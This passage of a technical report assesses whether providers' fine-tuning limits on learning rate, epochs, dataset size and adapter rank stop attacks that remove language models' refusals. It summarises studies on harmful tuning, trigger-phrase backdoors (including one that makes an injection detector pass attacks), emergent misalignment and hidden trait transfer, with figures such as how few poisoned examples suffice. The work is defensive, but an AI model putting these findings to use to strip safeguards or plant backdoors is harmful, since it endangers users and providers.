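Learning rate can have a very large effect on the loss of safety when the tuning data is openly harmful. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) compares two learning rates and two adapter sizes on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model. The researchers safety-trained the model themselves, once in the ordinary way and once with each of three methods meant to help it withstand harmful tuning: Vaccine, Booster and their own, Patcher. They then tuned each version on harmful data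 with LoRA. Their standard attack used 200 harmful examples and 800 mathematics problems, with a batch size of 4 and 2,000 steps, and the LoRA tests appear to use the same setup. The rates below are averages over three sets of harmful requests.

| Safety training | Rank 32, rate 0.00001 | Rank 32, rate 0.00005 | Rank 128, rate 0.00001 | Rank 128, rate 0.00005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.3% | 67.5% | 8.9% | 73.9% |
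| Vaccine | 16.5% | 78.7% | 51.0% | 80.9% |
| Booster | 0.4% | 62.7% | 12.0% | 74.2% |
| Patcher | 0.7% | 61.0% | 10.3% | 63.3% |

For the version with ordinary safety training, raising the learning rate fivefold added about 65 points at either rank, while raising the rank fourfold added less than 8. At the higher learning rate, even the best of the special training methods still allowed 61%. In this experiment, keeping the learning rate low protected the model far better than any of those methods did at the higher learning rate.

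The exact percentages are somewhat unreliable because they depend heavily on the judge. When the researchers trained all the weights instead of an adapter, the ordinary version's average rate after the standard attack was 51.1% according to their main judge, but between 13.5% and 21.6% according to four other language models. A jump from 1.3% to 67.5% is probably too large for the choice of judge to explain, but a small difference between two cells may not be meaningful.

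In the tests on all the weights, the ordinary version's harm rate was 57.3% at a learning rate of 0.00002, 79.9% at 0.00005 and 70.2% at 0.0001. The harm rate fell with larger batches, from 51.1% with a batch size of 4 to 37.4% with 8 and 31.9% with 16. If the researchers kept to 2,000 steps throughout, as in their standard attack, the larger batches reduced harm even though the model received just as many updates and saw the harmful examples more often.

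Settings chosen by the provider can also defeat particular attack data. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 on ten examples that Qi and colleagues had written to make a model obedient. The attack success rate was 45.8% with default settings and zero with the best settings. An attacker on a hosted service would choose the worst settings permitted, so this result shows what fixing the settings could achieve but is little evidence about the safety of allowing a wide range. These experiments also do not establish whether longer training can offset a low learning rate.

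High learning rates can make a model reason worse, which makes it less useful for complicated crimes even if it complies with every request. In the LoRA tests on Qwen2.5-1.5B, raising the rate reduced the ordinary version's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 16.0% to 9.0% at rank 32, and from 16.0% to 10.4% at rank 128. The Patcher version, however, became slightly more accurate at the higher rate.

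Other kinds of tuning may reduce performance on ordinary tasks less. *TokenBuncher* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared supervised attacks with attacks that use reinforcement learning, where the model produces its own answers and the training rewards the ones that a scoring system prefers. Reinforcement learning caused a 25.2% smaller loss of performance on ordinary tasks, and the resulting models did 50.1% better on a test of complex harmful tasks. Some hosted services offer this type of tuning, and a learning-rate cap tested only on supervised jobs may not work there.

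### Why large updates weaken refusals

One explanation is that a model reliably refuses harmful requests only while its weights stay within a small region around their original values, called a safety basin. When Kim and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.004 to a model's weights, the model had lost its safety training while its usefulness was declining only slowly. Among their fine-tuned models, those whose weights had moved further from the original tended to answer more harmful requests.

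A narrow basin would also explain why the learning rate matters more than the total distance suggests. Let S be the model's loss on refusals, so that a higher S means weaker refusals. A small update Δ changes S by approximately

change in S ≈ g·Δ + ½ΔᵀHΔ

Here g is the gradient of S, which gives its slope, and H is a matrix that describes its curvature. The slope term is proportional to the learning rate η. The curvature term is proportional to η², and it is large if the basin is narrow. Over T steps in unrelated directions, the curvature terms add up to something proportional to

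η² × T = η × (η × T)

If two jobs have the same η × T, the one with the higher learning rate therefore does more damage through curvature. Small batches make this worse because their noisier gradients put more of each update into directions unrelated to the customer's task.

The slope term matters when training on the customer's task directly weakens refusals. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that the gradient that improves a task often conflicts with the gradient that preserves safety. Task updates also affect a much wider part of the model than safety updates do, so they are likely to disturb the directions that safety training relies on. A larger batch would not remove this damage, because it gives a more accurate estimate of the whole gradient, including the part that harms safety.

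LoRA is another reason the loss of safety can jump suddenly as the learning rate rises. The first section's bound on the change to an original weight, α × ηT × (a₀ + ηT), contains ηT twice, so raising the learning rate fivefold multiplies the bound by between 5 and 25, depending on the size of the adapter's starting values. This fits the results on Qwen2.5-1.5B, where a fivefold increase took the ordinary version from 51.1% to 79.9% with all weights trained, but from 1.3% to 67.5% with a rank-32 adapter.

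How far the weights move explains only part of the harm. Kim and colleagues added a penalty for large weight changes, which should help if distance were all that mattered. It barely reduced harm on Dolly (from 16.0% to 14.4%) and didn't reduce it at all on Alpaca, though the penalty may have been too weak. Clipping, which shrinks unusually large gradients before each weight update, reduced harm on Dolly further, to 9.6%. Because Adam already adjusts for the overall size of the gradients, clipping mainly removes sudden spikes, so a few very large updates may cause much of the damage.

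A high learning rate can also erase bad behaviour. Guan and colleagues tuned a model on their selected examples, then continued training it on ordinary data at several learning rates. Much of the harmfulness survived, but when the new data consisted of clinical questions, which were quite unlike the first set, higher rates reduced it more than lower rates did. Forgetting would explain this, since large updates overwrite what the model learned before, whether that was to refuse or to comply.

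### Why a safe rate on one model may be unsafe on another

The effect of a learning rate on safety depends on how the model is tuned and on its original safety training. In tests on Qwen2.5-1.5B at a rate of 0.00001, the ordinary version answered 1.3% of harmful requests after tuning with a rank-32 adapter and 51.1% after tuning of all its weights. When the researchers replaced the AdamW optimizer with a newer one called Muon, the figure for all weights dropped to 7.1%. The original safety training also matters, since the Vaccine version answered 16.5% with the rank-32 adapter at the same rate. A provider therefore cannot conclude from the 1.3% result that a rate of 0.00001 is safe in other setups.

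Models differ just as much. Using their default settings and the Dolly dataset, Kim and colleagues got attack success rates of 16.0% for Llama-2, 49.0% for Phi-3 and 63.5% for Qwen2.5-3B, although some of the gap may reflect how often each model answered harmful requests before tuning. They also searched very different ranges of learning rates, from 0.00001 to 0.00005 for Llama-2-7B-Chat and from 0.00000002 to 0.000002 for the smaller Llama-3.2-1B. The lowest rate they tried for the Llama-2 model is five times the highest they tried for the Llama-3.2 model, so a cap suited to one could fall outside the useful range for the other.

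Amazon's permitted range of learning rates for its Nova models includes both rates in the Qwen grid. The grid doesn't establish that Nova loses its refusals between 0.00001 and 0.00005, because Nova has had different safety training, Amazon doesn't say which optimizer it uses, and a 1.5-billion-parameter open model is a poor stand-in for a commercial one. The grid is only a reason to test Nova at the upper end of its range.

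When a provider offers only a learning-rate multiplier and hides the base rate, outsiders can't compare its settings with learning rates tested on open models. Suppose experiments on an open model pointed to a maximum rate of 0.00002. The matching multiplier would be 2 if the provider's base rate were 0.00001, but 0.2 if it were 0.0001, and the usual default of 1 would then be five times too high. The provider might also use different base rates for different models, in which case a single maximum multiplier would permit different learning rates on each.

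The provider knows its base rate and can measure the effect directly. It could tune each model on several kinds of benign and harmful data, across the combinations of learning rate and batch size it plans to permit, and repeat each job with different seeds. Testing only the highest permitted learning rate could miss the worst result, because harm on Qwen2.5-1.5B was lower at 0.0001 than at 0.00005.

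## Does limiting training length or dataset size protect the model?

A limit on epochs would protect careless customers from some of the harm that long jobs cause, but it would do little to stop attackers, because harmful data can remove most of a model's refusals within a few passes. Limiting the number of training examples is even less effective. A small file can do more damage than a large one, and adding harmless examples barely reduces the effect of the harmful ones.

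The evidence on epochs looks contradictory. Some researchers found that harm kept rising as training went on, while others found that it levelled off early or fell.

### What happens after the first epoch

In 2023, Qi and colleagues found that benign data did most of its damage early in training. One epoch on Alpaca caused the jump from 5.5% to 31.8% on GPT-3.5 Turbo described in the first section, and one epoch on Dolly raised the model's rate of fully harmful answers from 4.5% to 23.9%. More epochs on Alpaca did not necessarily add harm, and Fraser and colleagues describe the change between one and five epochs in that experiment as a small decrease. Qi and colleagues suspected overfitting, in which a model fits its training examples so closely that it gets worse at other tasks, including answering harmful requests.

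*Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (January 2026) reports a steady rise instead. The researchers tuned three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 100 harmful examples, on about 7,500 school mathematics problems, and on more than 60,000 requests for database code. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) after different numbers of epochs.

| Training data | Model | 0 epochs | 5 epochs | 10 epochs | 20 epochs |
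|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.5% | 95.5% | 97.6% | 100% |
| Harmful | Mistral-7B-Instruct | 23.6% | 98.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Harmful | Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 12.1% | 98.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Mathematics | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.5% | 7.6% | 9.4% | 14.5% |
| Mathematics | Mistral-7B-Instruct | 23.6% | 29.4% | 34.5% | 42.0% |
| Mathematics | Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 12.1% | 14.5% | 19.3% | 31.6% |
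| Code | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.5% | 28.5% | 36.4% | 45.0% |
| Code | Mistral-7B-Instruct | 23.6% | 34.5% | 41.3% | 62.4% |
| Code | Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 12.1% | 27.0% | 39.4% | 52.8% |

The rate never fell from one test to the next in any row, so the upward trend is unlikely to be due to chance. But there are no results between 0 and 5 epochs, so it is unclear how much of the early increase came in the first epoch. On harmful data, the attack had almost fully succeeded by the fifth epoch, so longer training could add little.

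Fraser and colleagues tested their models after every epoch, up to five. Harm either rose or held steady with further training in all four combinations of two open models and two benign datasets. When they tuned Llama-3.2-1B on its own answers to the Dolly questions, the model was slightly safer than the original after one epoch but slightly less safe by the end. GPT-4o-mini was safer than its base model after three, four and five epochs, but OpenAI's own safeguards probably explain that.

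Longer training sometimes made models answer fewer harmful requests. Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, tuned six small models on 1,000 harmless examples, in English and in translations into eight other languages. One epoch in English raised the share of harmful requests that Google's Gemma-3-1B-IT answered from 30.2% to 65.5%. Training for three epochs instead of one seldom changed the models' rates much in English tests, but often lowered them in tests in the language of the training data. After five epochs, which the researchers tried in fewer settings, the rate frequently dropped to zero. They interpret this as a collapse of the models' general abilities.

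### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement disappears if we separate harmful from benign data. Harmful examples train the model directly to comply, so it soon stops refusing and further epochs change little, as Qi and colleagues found with 100 harmful examples. Benign examples weaken refusals only as a side effect, and the size of that effect depends on their content. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's rate reached 95.5% after five epochs on 100 harmful examples, or 500 examples in all. After 20 epochs on mathematics, its rate was 14.5%, although it had processed about 150,000 examples, 300 times as many.

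The learning rate probably explains some of the remaining difference. Hawkins and colleagues trained LoRA adapters at a constant rate of 0.00005, with a scaling factor α/r of 8. They put the effective learning rate at about 0.0004 and say they chose a high value so that the models would change enough on little data. At that rate, a single epoch may do most of the damage that benign data can do, and later epochs may start to destroy the model's other abilities. When they lowered the scaling factor to 2, Gemma-3-1B-IT answered 44.1% of harmful requests after one epoch in English, instead of 65.5%. They don't report how longer training changes that result, so this explanation is untested.

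The amount of training in an epoch also varies, because the number of steps depends on the size of the dataset and the batch. Fraser and colleagues used 14,624 examples and a batch size of 64, so one epoch was 229 steps. Hawkins and colleagues used only 1,000 examples, so their models processed fewer examples in five epochs than Fraser and colleagues' models did in one. Comparing epoch counts across studies therefore means little unless the datasets and batches are similar in size.

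Attack success rate can be misleading when a model loses general ability, because nonsense and refusals both count as failed attacks. After one epoch in English, Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model that Hawkins and colleagues tuned, answered 69.8% of harmful requests, down from 83.2%, but it also became less likely to answer harmless ones. In *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, by contrast, performance on the customer's task generally improved with more epochs while safety got worse.

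These results suggest that harm may rise with training while the model stays useful, then fall once training has damaged it. A high learning rate would make both happen sooner. No study here measured the full pattern on one model, but the fall would matter little in practice because customers have no reason to deploy a model that can't answer questions. A provider choosing an epoch limit should therefore look at the harm done by models that still perform their intended task.

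Random variation is large enough to explain the smaller disagreements. The widest spread Fraser and colleagues saw between runs with identical settings was nine percentage points, across five random seeds. Five draws from a normal distribution span about 2.3 standard deviations on average, so a nine-point range suggests a standard deviation of about 4 points. The difference between two runs would then have a standard deviation of about 5.5 points, so only differences above roughly 11 points would stand out clearly from random variation.

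By that standard, the small decrease between 1 and 5 epochs in 2023 is not evidence that safety recovers. The rise between 5 and 20 epochs on benign data is more convincing. It exceeds 11 points in five of the six benign rows in the table above and is 6.9 points in the sixth, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics.

Test scores can vary even when the model stays the same. Fraser and colleagues put the same requests to one tuned model five times, with some randomness in its answers, and got a different score each time. Scores generally varied more for tuned models than for the originals. In one run, a tuned Llama model told the user off for requesting racist abuse, but in another it wrote the abuse.

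The measured rate also depends on the judge. Fraser and colleagues used only one judge and cite other work on this point. In the experiments on Qwen2.5-1.5B, the main judge gave one model a rate more than twice as high as any of four other judges did. A trend within one study is more reliable than a comparison of levels between studies, because the same judge scored every point. Even then, a rising rate may not mean individual answers are getting worse. Llama-3.2-1B fulfilled more harmful requests as its training on Dolly continued, but the average toxicity of its hate-speech answers changed little.

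### What a limit on epochs would prevent

A limit would help benign customers somewhat. In the January 2026 results, stopping at 5 epochs instead of 20 lowered the rate by 7 to 17 percentage points on mathematics and by 17 to 28 points on code. Amazon already limits its Nova models to 5 epochs, while OpenAI permits 50. But 5 epochs on code still raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's rate from 1.5% to 28.5%. Results from Qi and colleagues and from Hawkins and colleagues suggest that even a one-epoch limit would leave some models much less safe. A limit that low would also hurt customers whose models need several passes over the data to learn their task.

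The provider would need suitable tests to choose the limit. After one epoch of tuning in English, Gemma-3-4B-IT answered harmful English requests about as often as before. When Hawkins and colleagues tuned the same model for one epoch in Portuguese and tested it in Portuguese, it answered four times as many harmful requests as the original. Testing only in English could therefore make a short job look safer than it is.

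For attackers, the type of data matters far more than the number of epochs or steps. The next table shows results from Qi and colleagues on Llama-2-7b-Chat. The Alpaca job used a learning rate of 0.00002 and a batch size of 128, and the other jobs used 0.00005 and 10. The step counts come from the formula in the first section. The "obedience" examples contain nothing harmful but train the model to prioritize following instructions.

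| Training data | Examples | Epochs | Steps | Fully harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obedience | 10 | 3 | 3 | 54.2% |
| Obedience | 10 | 5 | 5 | 72.1% |
| Obedience | 10 | 10 | 10 | 68.2% |
| Harmful | 10 | 5 | 5 | 50.0% |
| Harmful | 50 | 5 | 25 | 80.3% |
| Harmful | 100 | 5 | 50 | 80.0% |
| Alpaca (benign) | about 50,000 | 1 | about 390 | 16.1% |

Three steps on the obedience examples did more damage than about 390 steps on Alpaca, even though the upper bound on how far the weights could move was about 50 times as large for the Alpaca job. A step limit low enough to block the obedience job would also block ordinary customization.

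A strict epoch limit would have made a large difference in only one case, the attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten obedience examples. The model's harmfulness rate was 7.3% after 3 epochs, 49.1% after 5 and 87.3% after 10, so a limit of 3 would have prevented most of the damage. However, a customer could get around the limit by repeating examples within the file, so the provider would also need to check for repeats. The limit would also have done little against the attack with 100 harmful examples, where the number of epochs hardly mattered.

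An epoch limit looks more useful alongside another defence. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* tests four existing methods in which the provider adds its own safety examples during training. With DeepAlign, the most effective of them, the rate for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct trained on 100 harmful examples was 4.6% after 5 epochs, 10.8% after 10 and 26.4% after 20. With SafeTune, the least effective, it was 25.4% after 5 epochs and 64.7% after 20. Without any defence, it was at least 95.5% after 5, 10 and 20 epochs.

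With DeepAlign, stopping at 5 epochs instead of 20 would cut this attack's success by more than four-fifths. The researchers used one fixed file of harmful examples, and an attacker who designed the data around the defence might do better. Still, these are the most favourable results for an epoch limit against deliberate misuse, and they suggest that the right limit depends on the provider's other protections.

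### A maximum number of examples

A cap on dataset size would have to be impractically low to stop attacks that use openly harmful data. Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo for five epochs on 10, 50 and 100 harmful examples, and its rate of fully harmful answers reached 88.8%, 87.0% and 91.8%, respectively. Using 100 examples instead of 10 raised the rate by only 3 percentage points. OpenAI requires at least 10 examples, so even the lowest possible cap would have allowed the smallest of these files.

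Training on more examples can even reduce harm. Guan and colleagues tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on varying numbers of unusual but harmless-looking examples selected from Dolly. Harm peaked at about 50 to 100 examples and then declined. They suggest that larger selections contain more material unrelated to harmfulness. Because they took the highest-ranked examples first, each larger set also added less damaging ones. A cap of a few hundred examples would exclude many ordinary customers but still allow the dataset sizes that caused the most harm in this experiment.

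The number of examples alone is a poor guide to how harmful the model becomes. Training on all of Dolly, about 14,600 examples, raised the average harmfulness score from 1.18 to 1.61. Training on 100 random examples raised it to 1.21, and training on 100 selected examples raised it to 3.71. A rule based only on the number of examples would treat both sets of 100 the same and would be strictest with the full dataset, which did far less damage than the 100 selected examples.

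A maximum dataset size might help benign customers a little, because fewer examples usually mean fewer training steps. Training on the full dataset did more harm than training on 100 random examples, by 0.40 points for Dolly and 0.25 for Alpaca, but these differences are not much larger than the variation between repeated runs. Dataset size also matters less than content. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 50,000 ORCA examples and did almost no harm. A provider that wants fewer updates on large files can use a larger batch size and still accept all the data.

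### A minimum number of examples

The argument for a higher minimum dataset size is that attackers would have to mix their harmful examples with harmless ones, which might dilute the effect. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether dilution works against backdoors, in which a model behaves normally unless a request contains a secret trigger phrase. An attacker could plant a backdoor in their own training file, or in data that an unsuspecting customer collects from outside.

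The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a mixture of ordinary instructions, harmful requests paired with refusals, and harmful requests that contained the trigger and were paired with harmful answers. They call the last group poisoned, and always included as many refusals as poisoned examples. They trained for one epoch with a batch size of 32 and increased the ordinary data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

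The extra data had minimal effect. Success depended almost entirely on the absolute number of poisoned examples, even when they made up a hundredth of their former share. The researchers fitted a formula to the results, where n is the total number of examples, β is the number of poisoned ones, and the attack success rate (ASR) is a fraction between 0 and 1:

ASR ≈ 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

Each additional poisoned example shrinks the exponent by 14%, so n soon has little effect. According to this formula, an attacker would need about 17 poisoned examples in a file of 1,000 for a 50% success rate, and about 20 in a file of 100,000. The researchers warn that other formulas could fit the same data, so these numbers are only a guide.

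Souly and colleagues repeated the experiment on GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's hosted service, and the amount of ordinary data again made little difference. They also taught the model a harmless backdoor that made it switch from English to German. In files of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples, the backdoor's success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples.

The learning rate mattered more than file size. With 1,000 examples in total, lowering the learning-rate multiplier from 16 to 1 raised the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 20 to 90. Capping the multiplier would therefore have hindered this attack more than raising the minimum file size a hundredfold, though an attacker could probably write 90 examples without much trouble.

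Backdoors are a special case because the trigger marks when the model should apply what it learned from the poisoned examples. Ordinary data might be better at diluting an attack that has no trigger, but the available results don't suggest that it dilutes one enough to protect the model. In the experiments on Qwen2.5-1.5B described earlier, harmful examples made up a fifth of the training file and still undid most of the model's refusals at the higher learning rate. Guan and colleagues found that harm rose significantly when 1% of a 2,000-example file, or about 20 examples, came from their selection.

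Raising the minimum dataset size from 10 examples to 1,000 would also multiply the number of training steps by about 100 for every customer at the minimum, if the batch size and number of epochs stay the same. Customers with small datasets would have to collect more data, pad their files or give up, none of which would clearly make the model safer.

The content of the additional examples matters much more than their number. Qi and colleagues mixed refusals into the fine-tuning data for GPT-3.5 Turbo. With 100 harmful examples and no refusals, the rate of fully harmful answers was 91.8%. Adding 10 refusals lowered it to 72.1%, and adding 100 lowered it to 23.0%. For Alpaca, adding 250 refusals lowered the rate from 31.8% to 21.8%, and adding 1,000 did not lower it further.

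A provider could add such examples to every job, whatever the size of the customer's file. This would help benign customers and weaken simple attacks, but it would not reliably stop backdoors. In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, the training data contained a refusal for every poisoned example, and the model learned to refuse unless the trigger was present.

The order of the data can also matter. Souly and colleagues trained on the poisoned examples and refusals first and the ordinary data afterwards, instead of mixing them. Training on 100,000 ordinary examples brought the backdoor's success rate close to zero. A provider could copy this by training on its own clean data after the customer's job.

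However, a short final stage might not be enough. Guan and colleagues trained on their 100 selected examples and then on 2,000 clinical questions, and the average harmfulness score was still between 2.78 and 3.39, depending on the learning rate. A model trained on the clinical questions alone scored 1.31. A longer final stage would probably remove more of the harm, but it could also erase some of what the customer had trained the model to do.

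## Does a smaller adapter make harmful tuning harder?

A cap on adapter size would weaken some attacks but probably stop few of them. Researchers have broadly changed a model's behaviour with an adapter of rank 1, the smallest possible. They have also undone another model's safeguards by training an adapter on a single layer. Some attacks succeed more often at higher ranks, but comparisons at a single learning rate can exaggerate or reverse the effect of rank, and few experiments have separated the effects of rank and learning rate.

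### What a smaller adapter rules out

The case for a cap is that an adapter with fewer trainable numbers can learn less. It might have room for the customer's task but not for much else. For the 4,096 by 4,096 matrix in the first section, the size of the adapter grows in proportion to its rank:

| Rank | Numbers in the adapter | Share of the full matrix |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8,192 | 0.05% |
| 8 | 65,536 | 0.39% |
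| 32 | 262,144 | 1.56% |
| 128 | 1,048,576 | 6.25% |
| 2,048 | 16,777,216 | 100% |

Rank also limits the kind of change an adapter can make. If b₁ to b_r are the columns of B and a₁ to a_r are the rows of A, the adapter changes the matrix's output for an input x by

ΔWx = (α/r) × [b₁(a₁·x) + b₂(a₂·x) + … + b_r(a_r·x)]

Each term adds a fixed vector, b, in proportion to how strongly the input matches one pattern, a. A rank-1 adapter has one such term per matrix, so it can't make changes that depend on many separate patterns.

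*An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 finding by Arditi and colleagues that a single direction in a model's internal activations controls refusals. If so, even a rank-1 adapter might have enough capacity to weaken refusals.

A higher-rank adapter can match any lower-rank one with its extra terms set to zero, so the most harmful rank-32 adapter is at least as harmful as the most harmful rank-8 adapter. But training doesn't always find the most harmful adapter, so a lower rank can produce more unwanted behaviour in practice.

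### Attacks that succeed more often at higher ranks

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) provides the clearest support for a cap on adapter rank. Lelle tuned Qwen 2.5 1.5B to detect prompt injections, which are inputs written to hijack a language model, and planted a backdoor meant to make it classify any injection containing a trigger phrase as safe. With 25 poisoned examples, the backdoor worked 52.8% of the time at rank 8 and 100% of the time at ranks 16 and 32. Accuracy on ordinary inputs stayed between 95.4% and 96.6% at all three ranks, so the rank-8 adapter had enough capacity for the task but did not learn the backdoor reliably.

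An attacker could probably make up for the lower rank with more data. At rank 16, the backdoor worked 45.6% of the time with 18 poisoned examples and 56.1% with 19. Halving the rank thus weakened the attack about as much as removing six or seven examples.

The effect of rank was more gradual in *Poison with Style* (Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026), which describes an attack that makes a coding model write insecure code under certain conditions. For one type of vulnerability, the success rate rose only from 53.5% at rank 4 to 64.3% at rank 32, even though the rank-32 adapter had eight times as many trainable parameters. Tran and colleagues suggest that higher ranks capture complex changes better, but a cap at rank 4 would still have left this attack working more than half the time.

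Both of these attacks add a hidden behaviour and leave the model's other answers mostly unchanged. *TokenBuncher* directly measures the loss of refusals after tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on harmful examples, once with a rank-16 adapter and once by training all the weights. The table gives the share of harmful answers on two sets of requests and the accuracy on school mathematics problems.

| Training | HarmBench | StrongREJECT | Mathematics |
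|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.8% | 5.8% | 89.4% |
| Adapter | 36.5% | 63.6% | 49.6% |
| All weights, same learning rate | 38.3% | 65.5% | 33.2% |
| Adapter, ten times the learning rate | 41.0% | 66.5% | 35.0% |

At the same learning rate, the adapter was slightly less harmful than the fully tuned model on both sets. But the gaps were under two points, and each score has a standard error of more than two points because the sets contain only 400 and 313 requests. Raising the adapter's learning rate tenfold made it more harmful than the fully tuned model. In reinforcement learning attacks, the two methods scored the same on HarmBench (45.0%) and nearly the same on StrongREJECT (77.6% for the adapter and 78.6% for full tuning).

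The adapter also preserved more of the model's mathematical ability at the shared learning rate. In this experiment, a provider that allowed only adapters would have reduced the harm very little and left the attacker with a more capable model.

*SPQR* (2025) reports that benign fine-tuning degraded safety more as adapter rank increased from 4 to 8 to 16. Some of the safety methods it covers erase material from part of a model instead of teaching the model to refuse, so the trend may not hold for chat models.

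A provider might fix the rank for a different reason, to make adapters easier to inspect. Lelle found that a simple statistic of the adapter's weights separated poisoned from clean adapters at every rank tested, but the threshold depended on the rank. The threshold set at rank 16 missed every poisoned adapter at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32. A provider that offered a single rank would need only one threshold per model. But the method was much less reliable on a 7-billion-parameter model, so this benefit is uncertain for the larger models that providers host.

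### Behaviour that fits in a very small adapter

Rank-1 adapters can cause emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad answer makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. Rao and colleagues report that *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner et al., 2025) showed this, and they reproduced the result. They trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice and asked it eight harmless questions, 50 times each. Misaligned answers rose sharply with a rank-1 adapter, and also with a rank-32 adapter applied to many more of the model's matrices.

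This is weaker evidence about refusals. When Rao and colleagues tested their models on StrongREJECT, they saw no strong sign of misalignment. They explain that emergent misalignment mostly produces harmful answers to harmless questions and largely doesn't affect how models handle harmful requests. It could therefore leave the attack success rate (ASR) unchanged.

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, undid the safeguards of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, by training a rank-8 adapter on a single layer for only about 70 steps. In a model with 32 identical layers, a rank-8 adapter on one layer has a quarter as many parameters as a rank-1 adapter on all of them. Even a cap of rank 1, the strictest possible, would therefore permit adapters larger than this one.

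Hosted services usually decide which layers to train, so a provider could try to leave out the ones where harmful behaviour develops. But different behaviours seem to develop in different layers. Lelle traced the backdoor to the middle and later layers, where intervening on one type of matrix cut the response to the trigger from 73.3% to 3.3%. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) traced a hidden preference mainly to the first half of the layers. In both cases, other layers were also available for training, so if a provider excluded the layers identified, the behaviour might develop in others instead.

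Safety training seems to need little capacity. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) describes safety-training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with adapters of rank 4 to 20. Rank had only a slight effect, and very high ranks could make the model less safe. A similarly small adapter could plausibly be enough to train a model to stop refusing.

Low ranks can even strengthen an unwanted effect. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) studied how a model picks up hidden traits from another model's output. They told one copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to love cats and had it write number sequences, then tuned a second copy on about 25,800 of those sequences, which contained only numbers. The second copy named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time when tuned with a rank-1 adapter, compared with 3% when all weights were trained.

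When the researchers chose the best learning rate for each rank, the effect fell steadily from rank 1 to rank 256 for all four animals they tried. In two other forms of hidden transfer, low-rank adapters again picked up the trait more strongly than full fine-tuning did, although for some traits the adapter's rank made little difference.

Feng, Springer and colleagues suggest that restricted training favours simple solutions, and that a general preference for cats is a simple way to fit the numbers. Other restrictions had the same effect. With penalties on large adapter weights, a rank-256 adapter picked up the preference about as strongly as an unpenalized rank-8 adapter, or more strongly. In DPO, raising beta from 0.04 to 0.16 strengthened the transfer at every adapter size tested on one dataset. A higher minimum for OpenAI's beta setting, which would keep models closer to their starting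 point, could therefore make some hidden traits transfer more easily.

The cat experiments tested preference for a favourite animal, which is a simple trait, and the researchers expect more complex traits to need higher ranks. The experiments therefore do not show that low ranks make refusals easier to remove. The risk mainly concerns benign customers who train on another model's output, because they could pass on traits that neither they nor the provider can see in the training file.

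### Why the results disagree

The disagreement is partly about how much the adapter has to learn. In Nief and colleagues' experiments, a single direction in the adapter's weights accounted for most of the hidden preference at ranks below 64, so the remaining capacity added little. The insecure-code attack requires the adapter to learn more, since the model has to recognize a condition and then write working code with a particular flaw. A low rank should hinder that kind of attack more than one that only shifts a general tendency, such as how readily the model refuses.

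The best learning rate also changes with rank. Nief and colleagues used one learning rate for all ranks and found that hidden preferences spread most strongly at middle ranks. The model expressed a preference for wolves 9.1% of the time at rank 4, 50.4% at rank 32 and 22.0% at rank 256. Feng, Springer and colleagues reproduced this pattern with a preference for cats, then tuned the learning rate separately for each rank. The lowest ranks, which had barely responded at the shared learning rate, then showed the strongest effect. A provider that had tested only ranks 4 and 32 at the shared learning rate would have concluded that a low rank cap was protective.

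The factor α/r in the LoRA formula helps explain this. It multiplies the whole adapter, so the size of the change depends on whether α is fixed or rises with the rank. The table shows estimates of how the change in a weight differs when the rank falls from 32 to 8 at the same learning rate. That change is a sum of r terms, which may all push in the same direction or may be unrelated and partly cancel.

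| How α is set | Terms push the same way | Terms are unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| The same α at every rank | No change | Doubles |
| α equal to the rank | Falls to a quarter | Falls to half |

If α equals the rank, a smaller adapter moves the model less, but that is partly a learning-rate effect. The first section's bound on the change to a weight becomes r × ηT × (a₀ + ηT). Because η appears twice, a customer can offset a fourfold cut in rank by raising the learning rate by a factor of two to four. The provider would have to cap the learning rate as well, and much of the restriction would come from that cap.

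In Rao and colleagues' experiments, α/r was 256 for the rank-1 adapter and 2 for the rank-32 adapter. The rank-1 adapter had far fewer parameters, but this scaling gave each one much more influence. A provider that capped the rank would therefore also have to keep control of α, as Amazon, Google and OpenAI already do.

The effect of rank also depends on the amount of data. In Feng, Springer and colleagues' experiments, adapters of rank 32 and above barely picked up the love of cats from 10,000 number sequences. With 500,000, adapters of every rank they tested picked it up strongly, as did full fine-tuning. A comparison on one dataset can therefore show a large effect of rank that disappears on a bigger one.

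### What a fair test of a rank cap would look like

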